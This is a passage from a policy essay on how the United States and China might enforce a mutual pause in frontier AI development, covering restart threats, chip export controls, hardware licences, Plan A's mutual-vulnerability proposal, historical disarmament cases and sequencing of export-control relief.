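| 60% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 11.15 | month 2.9 |

A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the follower in every row. As the leader's share grows, the follower gets less from complying, so breaking out becomes more tempting. The follower also gains slightly less from the agreement as a whole and will pay less for monitoring. When the leader's share is 60 per cent, the two effects together end the agreement within three months.

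The follower's threat to restart also weakens. With these payoffs, a country that expects to get less than a third of control in a race would rather wait than restart. The leader could then cheat without fear of retaliation, and the follower would have little reason to sign.

An advantage that the leader keeps during the pause can therefore backfire. Gan models hardware restrictions as a 25 per cent cut in the follower's own research speed, which lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Research capacity doubles every year in the model, so the cut sets the follower back by about five months of growth. By itself, this would keep cooperation possible until about month 24 instead of month 18.9. But if the restrictions also led both governments to expect the leader to win 55 per cent of control, cooperation would end around month 16, earlier than with no restrictions.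 The two effects cancel out when the leader's expected share is about 53 per cent.

Gan does not combine the two effects, and nobody knows how much chip controls change what governments expect from a race. Still, a lever that gives the leader more time can also make the follower unwilling to cooperate, and in this example a difference of three percentage points is enough.

### The levers on offer

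A lever has to be strong enough to matter, but its holder should also be able to undo the damage if the alarm was false. At the low error rate used earlier, each side has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of wrongly acting as if the other had cheated. The chance that neither side makes this mistake during a ten-year pause is only about 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single-use lever with permanent effects looks much worse over ten years than over one.

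| Lever | Strength | Can its holder undo it? | Danger of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to restart | High while catch-up time remains and a race looks survivable | Only if the other side agrees to stop again | Preparing to restart looks like preparing to cheat |
| Retained chip controls | Slow, since they do not affect chips already delivered | Yes, by approving sales | The holder can use them for trade or other disputes |
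| Licences that lapse | Depends on how often chips need a new licence | Yes, by renewing the licence | The issuer can stop innocent users by doing nothing |
| Shutdown device held by the rival | Very high, unless the owner has disabled it | Yes if it only switches chips off, no if it destroys them | The rival can cripple an economy at will |
| Data centres in third countries | Very high, if an attack comes in time | No | As above, and the host country gains leverage too |

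Apart from the restart, chip controls are the only one of these options that a government could keep without building anything new, but they take effect slowly. If the United States stopped all sales on the day it discovered a breakout, the Chinese project would keep the chips it had. If the project's computing power would otherwise have doubled in six months, it would have half as much as planned at the end of that time. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, its research would then be about 29 per cent slower than planned. That would help, but it would not stop a project already close to catching up.

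China also has a supply lever, because it leads the world in rare earths and chipmaking needs refined rare earths. Each government could therefore threaten the other's supplies. But governments also use both levers in ordinary trade policy, so one that lost access to a material might not be able to tell whether its rival was punishing a violation or bargaining over tariffs.

Hardware licences could work faster. A chip would stop running when its digital licence expired. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include such "offline licensing" in their design for a global pause button, along with built-in caps on computation and remote shutdown of large clusters. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

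A lapsing licence has an advantage over a remote off switch because a cheater can block a shutdown command, whereas blocking a licence renewal makes the chip stop. But a broken connection or a bureaucratic delay also stops chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Longer licences reduce this problem but weaken the lever. If licences last 30 days and expire on staggered dates, half the cheater's chips are still running 15 days after the issuer stops renewing them.

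### Letting the rival hold the switch

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts, takes mutual vulnerability much further. Under the plan, if the deal collapses, both countries would lose the computing power they have added since signing it and return to roughly the position they started from.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how this would work. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily reach them, and American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China puts its data centres in Canada, and its chips need messages from the United States. If either country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the cheater's data centres. The data centres are abroad because an attack on the rival's home territory could easily start a war.

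The plan needs such a drastic lever because it lets computing power grow. Forethought puts the growth at about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times as much computing power, a runaway process of AI systems improving AI would go about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. By 2033 a 30-day licence would be almost useless. Licences would have to be renewed daily or hourly, so each country's economy would depend on its rival's constant permission.

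Forethought sees three ways in which the arrangement could fail, and is most worried by the last.

1. Inspectors may take days to notice a violation, by which time the cheater could have copied its models and methods to another site.
2. The attack may come too late, because the cheater has disabled the shutdown devices or sent troops to defend its data centres.
3. The honest side may decide not to attack.

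The third problem is whether the threat is credible, which is also a problem for the threat to restart development. Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy the American data centres, knowing that it will lose its own, or it can keep its own and race. The fear of retaliation that keeps both sides from firing in nuclear deterrence could here keep the honest side from punishing the cheater.

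The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. Under Plan A, each country keeps its pre-deal share of chips in storage, safe from destruction. By 2040 China would have about half as much active computing power as the United States, but only about a tenth as much after mutual destruction. Although the lever looks the same on both sides, using it would therefore be much less attractive to China than to the United States, and Washington would know this.

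Destroying the data centres would not be enough either, because a cheater with intact chip factories and large numbers of robots could quickly rebuild. The factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, which by the late 2030s could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Companies would lobby hard against this, and Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chips.

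Forethought tentatively proposes handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the computing power grows, programming them to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but it would also remove people's last chance to recognise a false alarm. It is also hard to reconcile with the reported agreement in Shenzhen on keeping humans in charge of major military operations.

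A better response may be to reduce the need for a lever. If an agreement limited the growth of computing power, a breakdown would be less sudden, and an ordinary restart would have more time to work. Forethought leans towards this approach, partly because governments can add chips later if they need them, whereas nobody will want to destroy chips already earning money. It admits that slow progress through better software may be harder to make safe, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

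### Using a lever for something else

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, is mainly about the danger of abuse. It argues that the plan explains in detail how each country could ruin the other, but has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement short of that. In the plan's own scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators do not. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

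Either president could find other uses for the lever. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips. It might also fear that an erratic American president would pull the lever over an unrelated quarrel. Before signing, both governments would have to weigh this concrete risk against a diffuse and uncertain risk from AI.

Another point in the critique is that radar can show whether missiles are on their way. Evidence that an AI agreement had been violated would more likely be disputed information about a training run, interpreted by experts who often disagree. Each government would then suspect that its rival might claim a violation whenever doing so was convenient.

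A defender of the plan replied that its designers had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better decision procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, they thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation. That may be true if the alternative is an unregulated race, but the argument is weak for a government that doubts the race is so dangerous. A government will also want to know the decision procedure before it gives a rival power over its economy.

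One partial solution is a lever that can be applied in small steps. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster, the other side could let the licences lapse on 2 per cent of the violator's chips for a week, and on more if the violator refused access. The violator would lose money but not be ruined, and renewing the licences would reverse the step. The treaty could also require a joint panel to confirm the finding before any larger step. But the panel would need time to do this, and it would have less time the faster AI can progress after a breakout.

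Siting data centres in third countries involves more governments, each with its own interests. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when host governments would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. Canada would host targets for its closest ally. Mongolia lies between China and Russia and could hardly protect American property against either. A host could also seize the data centres or threaten to cut their power.

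A third frontier power would make the arrangement even harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop a European breakout on its own, and Forethought warns that China and Europe could break out together.

### A pause without a quick restart

The hardwired pause is nearly the opposite of this, because it would remove the quick restart for everyone. Three members of the October group explain in Mint that once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old training chips so that nobody could use them in a new race. Some of the new chips might have a single approved model permanently built into their circuits. Factories would have to change their production before anyone could resume training.

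This delays the leader's response, but it delays a cheater equally, so the threat that holds Gan's agreement together still works. Suppose either country needs B months to produce enough training chips, and the follower then needs T months to catch up. If the leader found the breakout at once, it would also need B months to restart, so it could lose up to B + T − B = T months before responding, the same as before. Making chips is also easier to notice than running them, so inspectors would probably find the breakout sooner.

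The calculation changes if the follower has cheated by hiding enough of its old training chips to catch up. If the leader needs 24 months to make new chips, a follower with a catch-up time of 12 months is ahead long before the leader can train anything. A count that misses some chips is therefore more dangerous under a hardwired pause than under one that leaves everybody's chips in place. The three authors acknowledge that a pause may not last without a sufficiently complete count.

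This is less alarming because the hidden stock would have to be very large. Training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. But more efficient training methods would gradually reduce the number of chips a cheater needed, and the group acknowledges that the length of the pause would depend on such gains.

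The United States and China might also need different amounts of time to rebuild. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, which depends on mirrors from one German company. Fithian says that China can make the second-best type of machine but still needs foreign components. If the pause collapsed, the United States could probably get training chips from its allies sooner than China could make them. A hardwired pause would thus leave the United States with a lever that the agreement doesn't mention, and China would probably ask for something in return.

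The group relies on a different kind of deterrent. It argues that the two governments would be playing a repeated game, in which a cheater could gain much less immediately than it would lose if the agreement broke down. Repetition supports cooperation between patient governments, but the group concedes that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience. Repetition also helps less if one successful breakout ends the game by giving the winner lasting control.

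The proposal also allows for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. These preserves might also serve as a shared reserve of chips. A treaty could give the injured side access to them once a joint body confirmed a violation, which would restore the option of restarting development without leaving either country ready to do so alone. The proposal does not include this arrangement, and somebody would have to guard the reserve, but it would at least address the most obvious gap in the design.

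### What happened to states that disarmed

People who oppose giving up a lever often mention Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

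Ukraine had the warheads, but Moscow held the codes needed to launch them. Ukrainian engineers could perhaps have gained control in time, since the country had built many Soviet missiles. But they would have needed to maintain the warheads without Russian help, and Ukraine would have risked isolation or a Russian attack in the meantime. Ukraine therefore gave up a potential lever rather than a working deterrent, and in return it got fuel for its power stations, American aid and the promises.

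Ukraine in 1992 resembled a country with data centres full of chips that run only on another country's licences. An American government would be in a much stronger position during a pause because it would have its own chips, staff and code. Canada and Mongolia under Plan A would be closer to Ukraine's position.

The memorandum offers a more useful lesson than the missiles. It required its signatories to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council if Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions arose. Russia, one of the signatories, has a veto in the Council. The document set no penalty for a signatory that broke its commitments, so each response in 2014 and 2022 had to be improvised. An AI agreement with strong promises but no agreed consequence for breaking them would have the same weakness, however good its inspections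 were.

Libya is often said to have lost more, even though it gave up less. It had bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design but was far from having a bomb when Muammar Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States and Britain removed much of the nuclear equipment, and Libya got sanctions relief and better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO bombed Libya during an uprising, under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

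Libya's disarmament deal did not protect Gaddafi from being bombed in 2011 in a conflict over something else, and North Korea has pointed to his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. Libya probably would not have had a usable weapon by then even if it had continued its programme. Still, Chinese and American officials could reason about AI as North Korea did about its weapons. A rival might comply fully with a pause and still exploit the weakness it created in a separate dispute, for instance over Taiwan.

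South Africa is the case in which disarmament went well. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in 1993. International inspectors then had to reconstruct the programme's history without many of the technical records, which South Africa had already destroyed. They found no sign that it had kept any bombs.

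South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without any rival having to disarm in exchange. The wars on its borders were ending, Soviet influence in the region was fading, and apartheid was coming to an end. The government no longer had much use for the bombs, and giving them up helped to end the country's isolation. South Africa also kept highly enriched uranium under international inspection, so it did not give up everything that might be useful later. Its example supports disarming without a lever when the threat has gone, which is hardly the situation between the United States and China.

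In all three cases, a weaker state disarmed while the great powers kept their weapons. A mutual pause would leave both parties with armies, nuclear weapons and most of their AI. The comparison is therefore a better guide to the fears of a smaller country, or of a follower asked to stop permanently while behind the leader, than to what would happen to a superpower that stops training models for a year.

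### One-sided and shared levers

Without any lever, a party that has stopped depends on its rival's goodwill, which can change with an election or a crisis. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues more broadly that nuclear arms control offers AI a good template, with thresholds, verification and crisis channels, but that AI has no equivalent means of enforcement. A pause would therefore fail as soon as one party suspected the other of cheating. For this reason, the article favors rules that help a country even if its rival ignores them, such as human control over lethal force.

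The article goes too far, because suspicion ends a pause only if the suspicious side has no better option than to restart at once. It could first demand an inspection or apply a small, reversible penalty. The article also says that nobody can inspect AI as they would a reactor, but this objection is much weaker for chips than for models. The article is right, though, that a paused party with no means of enforcement has little to offer except trust.

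A lever held by only one side creates the opposite problem. If the United States kept its chip controls during a pause and China had nothing comparable, China would have to stop development while the United States decided, month by month, what hardware China could buy. Chinese leaders could easily see that as submission, and opponents at home would certainly call it that. The American promise would also be less credible, since China could do little if the United States broke it.

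Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, says the deal has to be worth having even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. It also argues that China might welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. The critique of Plan A questions whether China sees itself as losing, given its strength in batteries, robots and electricity. The plan's defender answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

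Equality also has a disadvantage for the leader. Under Plan A, China would learn the leading American methods and nearly catch up in computing power. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would start the new race in a much better position than it has today. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, though it thinks the plan reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance. An American government might well weigh these two dangers differently.

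The most practical first pause would probably leave both countries' chips and laboratories intact, give each country an explicit right to restart, and add a small penalty that either could impose and withdraw. Short licences on a few per cent of each country's chips could serve as the penalty once both sides trusted the hardware. Until then, a pause would have to rely on the right to restart, backed by American chips and Chinese rare earths. The threat to restart is least believable in the first months, when neither side knows whether the other will comply.

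## Chip export controls before, during and after a pause

The United States already restricts the chips that China can buy, so negotiators of a pause would have to decide what happens to those restrictions. Washington could tighten them first and negotiate once its lead had grown. It could loosen them first, to persuade Beijing that a pause is not another way of holding China back. Or it could lift them in stages in exchange for limits that inspectors can check. Which order works depends mostly on how Beijing would react, and its response to four years of controls gives some idea of that.

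### The record since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, just below the rules' thresholds. BIS tightened the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. Earlier American policy had aimed to keep China a certain distance behind. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* quotes the national security adviser of the time on the new aim, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

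China retaliated by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, after President Biden expanded the chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, it imposed export controls on seven rare earths. The same month, the United States began requiring an export licence for the H20.

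Trump then changed course and, in August 2025, let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales to China if they gave the US Treasury 15 per cent of the revenue, after first asking for 20 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). But China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to ask whether the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. That autumn the regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

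In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much more capable chip. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a commentary that relies on press reports, describes what followed. A rule in January imposed a 25 per cent tariff and required every chip to pass through American territory for testing, which is unlikely to have eased Chinese worries about tampering. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had shipped because Beijing had told the firms to pause their orders and use Chinese chips. The firms seem to have wanted the H200s, since AI Frontiers mentions reported orders for more than 2 million.

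Chinese developers had also been renting American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. BIS restricted these rentals on 16 November 2026 in its rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The rule appeared on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

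No US administration has publicly offered to lift chip controls in return for a limit on AI development. The record therefore shows how China responds to pressure and to relief, but not how it would respond to such an offer.

### Controls first, then talks

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the case for tightening first. He led US policy towards China on AI in Biden's National Security Council, and he wrote the piece before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. His argument has four steps:

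1. China cares more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists misusing a model, and at eight months behind it thinks it can catch up.
2. While it thinks so, it will not accept limits that stop it from catching up, and would probably break them if it did.
3. Closing the loopholes in the controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months.
4. China would then see American AI as a serious threat and would welcome even modest limits on it. It would also keep its own promises, because it would fear being caught and punished.

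McGuire calls this "maximum pressure". Safety talks could continue in the meantime, but they would exclude export controls. As evidence for his view of Chinese motives, he cites the 2024 Geneva meeting, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. An opponent could interpret the same meeting as a sign that China would talk seriously only if the United States eased the controls.

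The third step takes time because a lead can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. If tighter controls cut Chinese progress to half the American speed, the lead would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18, and 32 months to reach 24. With a start in May 2026, China would be ready to negotiate in 2028 or 2029. That would be too late if dangerous systems arrived sooner.

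The fourth step explains why China would sign but not why the United States would. A US government with a two-year lead over a rival that has "little leverage", as McGuire puts it, would have less reason to limit itself than today's government has. Bessent already sees the lead as the best defence.

#### How much tighter controls would add

Gan's model starts from a 12-month catch-up time, and Gan also estimates how much a country could lengthen that time. The estimates assume that the leader pauses alone while the follower races. Gan models hardware restrictions as slower growth and slower research, and better protection of American methods as slower diffusion.

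| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Longest pause that keeps the lead (months) | Risk of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 13.4 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 15.2 | 25% | 18% |

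The risk estimates apply to a scenario in which an all-out race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Gan does not model what the controls would cost or whether anyone could enforce them.

Small cuts of equal size to the follower's research and to diffusion delay catch-up by about the same amount. Slowing diffusion looks more effective in the table, which compares a 50 per cent cut in diffusion with a 25 per cent cut in research. In the simple formula, a small percentage cut in the follower's research adds that percentage of the current lead to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead, the lead and the difference are both six months, so a 10 per cent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

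A 25 per cent cut in research speed would also be hard to achieve with chip controls. Under Gan's square-root rule, China would have to lose 44 per cent of its computing power (0.75² is about 0.56). If the November rule removed every rented chip, and those chips made up a quarter of China's computing power, Chinese research would slow by about 13 per cent. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 12.9 months instead of 12.

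McGuire could reply that controls do more if they have years to work before a pause starts. In the simple model, the extra years help if controls slow diffusion, but hardly help if they slow only China's own research. With the same starting numbers, the gap settles where the follower's research and diffusion together match the leader's speed. If China's own research stopped completely, the American lead would settle at 7.5 months instead of six. An 18-month lead would require diffusion at a third of its present rate. The model probably exaggerates this difference, because it assumes that learning from American work requires no chips, whereas Chinese laboratories need chips to train on what they copy. Still, chip controls alone seem unlikely to produce a lead of 18 to 24 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind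 if it could not follow American work at all.

Export controls have more effect later in a pause because they slow the growth of the follower's research capacity. If that capacity grows half as fast, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 10.0 months after one year of pause and 8.2 after two, compared with 8.2 and 5.1 at the full rate. But a growth limit on both countries would have the same effect on the follower without giving one country control over the other's chip supply.

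#### When this lever wears out

China's own chip production will decide how long the controls matter. McGuire says it will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than is available to Chinese firms:

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
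|---|---|---|
| **Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales** | 17 times | 5 times |

The effect of strict controls would range from modest, if Chinese factories do well, to enormous, if they struggle. Under strict controls, the American advantage would reach a factor of 12 in 2027. If Chinese production grows fast after that, Washington would have the most to bargain with around 2027. The lead that McGuire wants to bargain from would not exist until a year or two later.

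Which column comes true depends partly on exports of chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection that ending these exports now could leave China producing about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines are an older generation of circuit-printing tools that China still buys. The projection comes from a think tank run by Saif Khan, who helped design the controls in government, so it is not neutral. But the logic is hard to fault, because a ban on chips pushes Chinese buyers towards Chinese factories, and a ban on tools limits what those factories can make.

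China can push back against chip controls before its own factories catch up. Its retaliation in 2025 was effective enough to make Trump back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the H200 decision to the same fear of disrupted trade. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reports. If so, Chinese pressure had already weakened enforcement of American controls before anyone tightened them.

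### Threatening controls instead of imposing them

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect China to refuse any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to use export controls as a bargaining threat, throttling China's AI through trade unless it agrees to a mutual deal. They do not favor racing, and argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's progress made collaboration the rational American response.

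Some invented numbers show why the threat and the better offer need each other. Suppose the Chinese government values its options like this:

| Option | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Race on without new controls | 5 |
| Pause on equal terms | 4 |
| Race on under severe controls | 3 |
| Pause while permanently behind | 2 |

Without a threat of controls, China races, because it prefers an unrestricted race (5) to an equal deal (4). A threat alone doesn't help if the deal would keep China behind, because China prefers even a race slowed by controls (3) to that deal (2). China agrees only if it is offered equality and would face severe controls if it refused. The common ceiling discussed earlier is one way to offer equality.

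This works only if China believes that the controls will come if it refuses and that they will not come if it accepts. Washington has weakened both beliefs. Its retreat in 2025 gives Beijing some reason to expect another. It has also already imposed much of what it could threaten, since the best chips were already off limits and the November rule now covers rented ones. The main remaining options are chipmaking tools, advanced memory, the unused H200 licences and stricter enforcement. Once Washington has imposed those as well, it can offer only to remove them, and China would have to trust it to do so.

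McGuire thus disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about what should motivate China to negotiate, as well as about timing. McGuire wants China to negotiate because it has lost hope of catching up, while Goldstein and Salib want it to negotiate because a deal would end its inferiority. A Chinese leader seems more likely to sign the second kind of deal, but an American president would find it much harder to defend at home.

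Beijing probably won't see much difference at first between a pause and chip export controls. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain China's technology. When Amodei paired his call for pacing with tighter export controls, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering and the Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). Some American supporters of pacing do see the two as inseparable. In Rhodium Group's summary, they believe the United States can slow down only if something slows China as well.

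### Relief first, or as part of the price

The opposite view is that the controls themselves hinder an agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the technology contest has delayed an international framework for AI safety. Three separate arguments support this view, and some are better than others.

Relaxing export controls would probably slow China's move towards chip self-reliance a little, but nothing suggests that it would stop it. The controls surely help Huawei, because Chinese firms that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives it money to improve its chips. But China's drive for its own chip industry long predates the controls (Carnegie Endowment, December 2025), and the government had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei products even when foreign ones were available. When the US offered first the H20 and then the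 H200 in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying either.

Chip export controls undermine Beijing's trust in Washington. In a Center for China Analysis essay, Paul Triolo describes how the controls gradually spread from a narrow set of technologies to large parts of the chip industry. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes the policy for having no well-defined measure of success. From Beijing's side these are the same problem, because if Washington can't say what the controls are meant to achieve, China can't know what it would have to do to end them, and may face another round whatever it does.

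**Unconditional chip controls remove an incentive to sign.** A country that already faces a penalty has less to lose by misbehaving. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that denying China chips makes good international standing worth less to it and so weakens its reasons to avoid military aggression. That claim is speculative, but the argument about a pause does not depend on it. A government that expects chip controls with or without an agreement cannot avoid them by signing.

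Relief would also make chips easier to count, a practical argument that its supporters rarely make. The chips that Nvidia sells openly come with export records and a known buyer, but Washington has no such records for smuggled or Chinese-made chips. When these replace openly sold chips, the eventual count becomes less complete.

Easing export controls has a serious drawback, however, because nobody can take back a delivered chip. If the ten or so cleared firms bought their full allowance, they would have about 750,000 H200s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so at the H100 speed assumed earlier, 75,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly 39 days. The chips would remain useful for years after the goodwill had faded.

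The H200 decision is the closest thing to a test, and it went badly for the advocates of relief. According to the Carnegie analysis, Trump doesn't seem to have received anything for it. He had already secured a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering chips. But Washington did not ask for a limit on AI either, and it attached a tariff and inspections in the United States. The episode shows that relief gets little in return when no concession is requested, but it is weaker evidence about relief offered as part of a bargain.

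Tech Trenches reports that Beijing was still asking for looser controls before the September summit, and had separately sought access to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Beijing turned down finished chips while asking for the means to make its own, which makes sense if it wants independence, since H200s keep China dependent on American supply while memory and chipmaking tools reduce that dependence. In that case, the concessions Beijing values most would also reduce American leverage fastest, and negotiators can't avoid this by offering other concessions.

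### Trading controls for verified limits

Under the remaining order, a control is loosened each time China takes a verifiable step. The nearest precedent is an exchange in which neither side's step involved limiting AI.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least half owned by them. A listed firm could no longer buy through a subsidiary with another name. In October China widened its rare-earth controls and added an ownership rule of its own. Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. As a result, China's commerce ministry suspended its Announcements 55 to 58, 61 and 62 from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025).

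Both suspensions were therefore due to end within a day or so of each other in November 2026. They did not end, but neither side made them permanent:

- On 24 September, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months, until 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).
- On 9 November, BIS published a final rule extending the suspension to that date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that the Affiliates Rule itself is unchanged and will come back unless BIS acts again.
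- The same day, China extended its rare-earth suspension to 10 January, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.
- On 24 November, China extended the separate suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January.

On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond, according to Voice of America. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

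Parts of this exchange would carry over to a pause. Each side could see that the other had acted, because each had to publish a legal notice. Each suspension also expires automatically, so a party that feels cheated can restore its restriction by doing nothing. The exchange was also more durable than it looked, since China extended its mineral suspension eight days after BIS restricted rented chips on 16 November. Perhaps China saw the new rule as outside the bargain, or perhaps it was waiting until January to respond.

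Other parts are discouraging, because both governments in effect created restrictions and then won concessions for suspending them, which gives them a good reason to create more. The Affiliates Rule was a month old when the two presidents met, and most of the Chinese measures had not yet taken effect. Renewal two months at a time also suits a trade quarrel better than a pause, during which operators of data centres and chip factories would need to plan years ahead.

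A version for AI would have to match each piece of relief to a limit of similar weight, and start with relief that Washington could take back. One possible sequence would be:

1. China declares its large data centres, and the United States extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule for several years.
2. China admits inspectors to a sample of those data centres, and its companies may rent a fixed amount of computing power from American cloud firms.
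3. Both countries verifiably stop training models above the limit, and the United States licenses sales of inference-only chips.

Renting out access to chips is a better early concession than selling them, because the supplier can end access within hours and can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long. Inference-only chips cannot be recalled once sold, but they add little to the danger of a breakout from the pause. Controls on chipmaking tools would be the last to be eased, if they are eased at all.

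China would quickly see that the US could withdraw everything it had granted in the first two steps, possibly over a dispute about Taiwan or soybeans, while inspectors would keep what they had learned. China could make its own steps just as reversible, for example by allowing inspections for three months at a time and keeping its rare-earth controls suspended instead of repealing them. It would also keep building its own chips, so relief from export controls would matter less to it over time, which gives the US a reason to make a deal early and China a reason to wait.

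AI Frontiers suggests capping the risk to the United States by pegging the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage. But a chip no better than the local product isn't much of a reward. It could still be useful to China, which can't currently make enough chips, though the United States would then have to limit the number sold as well as the quality.

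Offering China relief from export controls in exchange for limits on AI development also conflicts with advice from people who otherwise disagree. McGuire wants safety talks kept separate from export controls so that China cannot bargain the controls away. The Korea Times also wants safety talks kept separate from economic competition, for fear that existential risks will become bargaining chips. They are probably right when the talks concern sharing information about incidents. But a pause would restrict the same industry as the controls, and China would hardly agree to stop training without also negotiating over its chip supply. It would also want to know what would happen to the controls after the pause. If they stayed in place, China would still develop AI more slowly than the United States, even if both countries resumed training on the same day.

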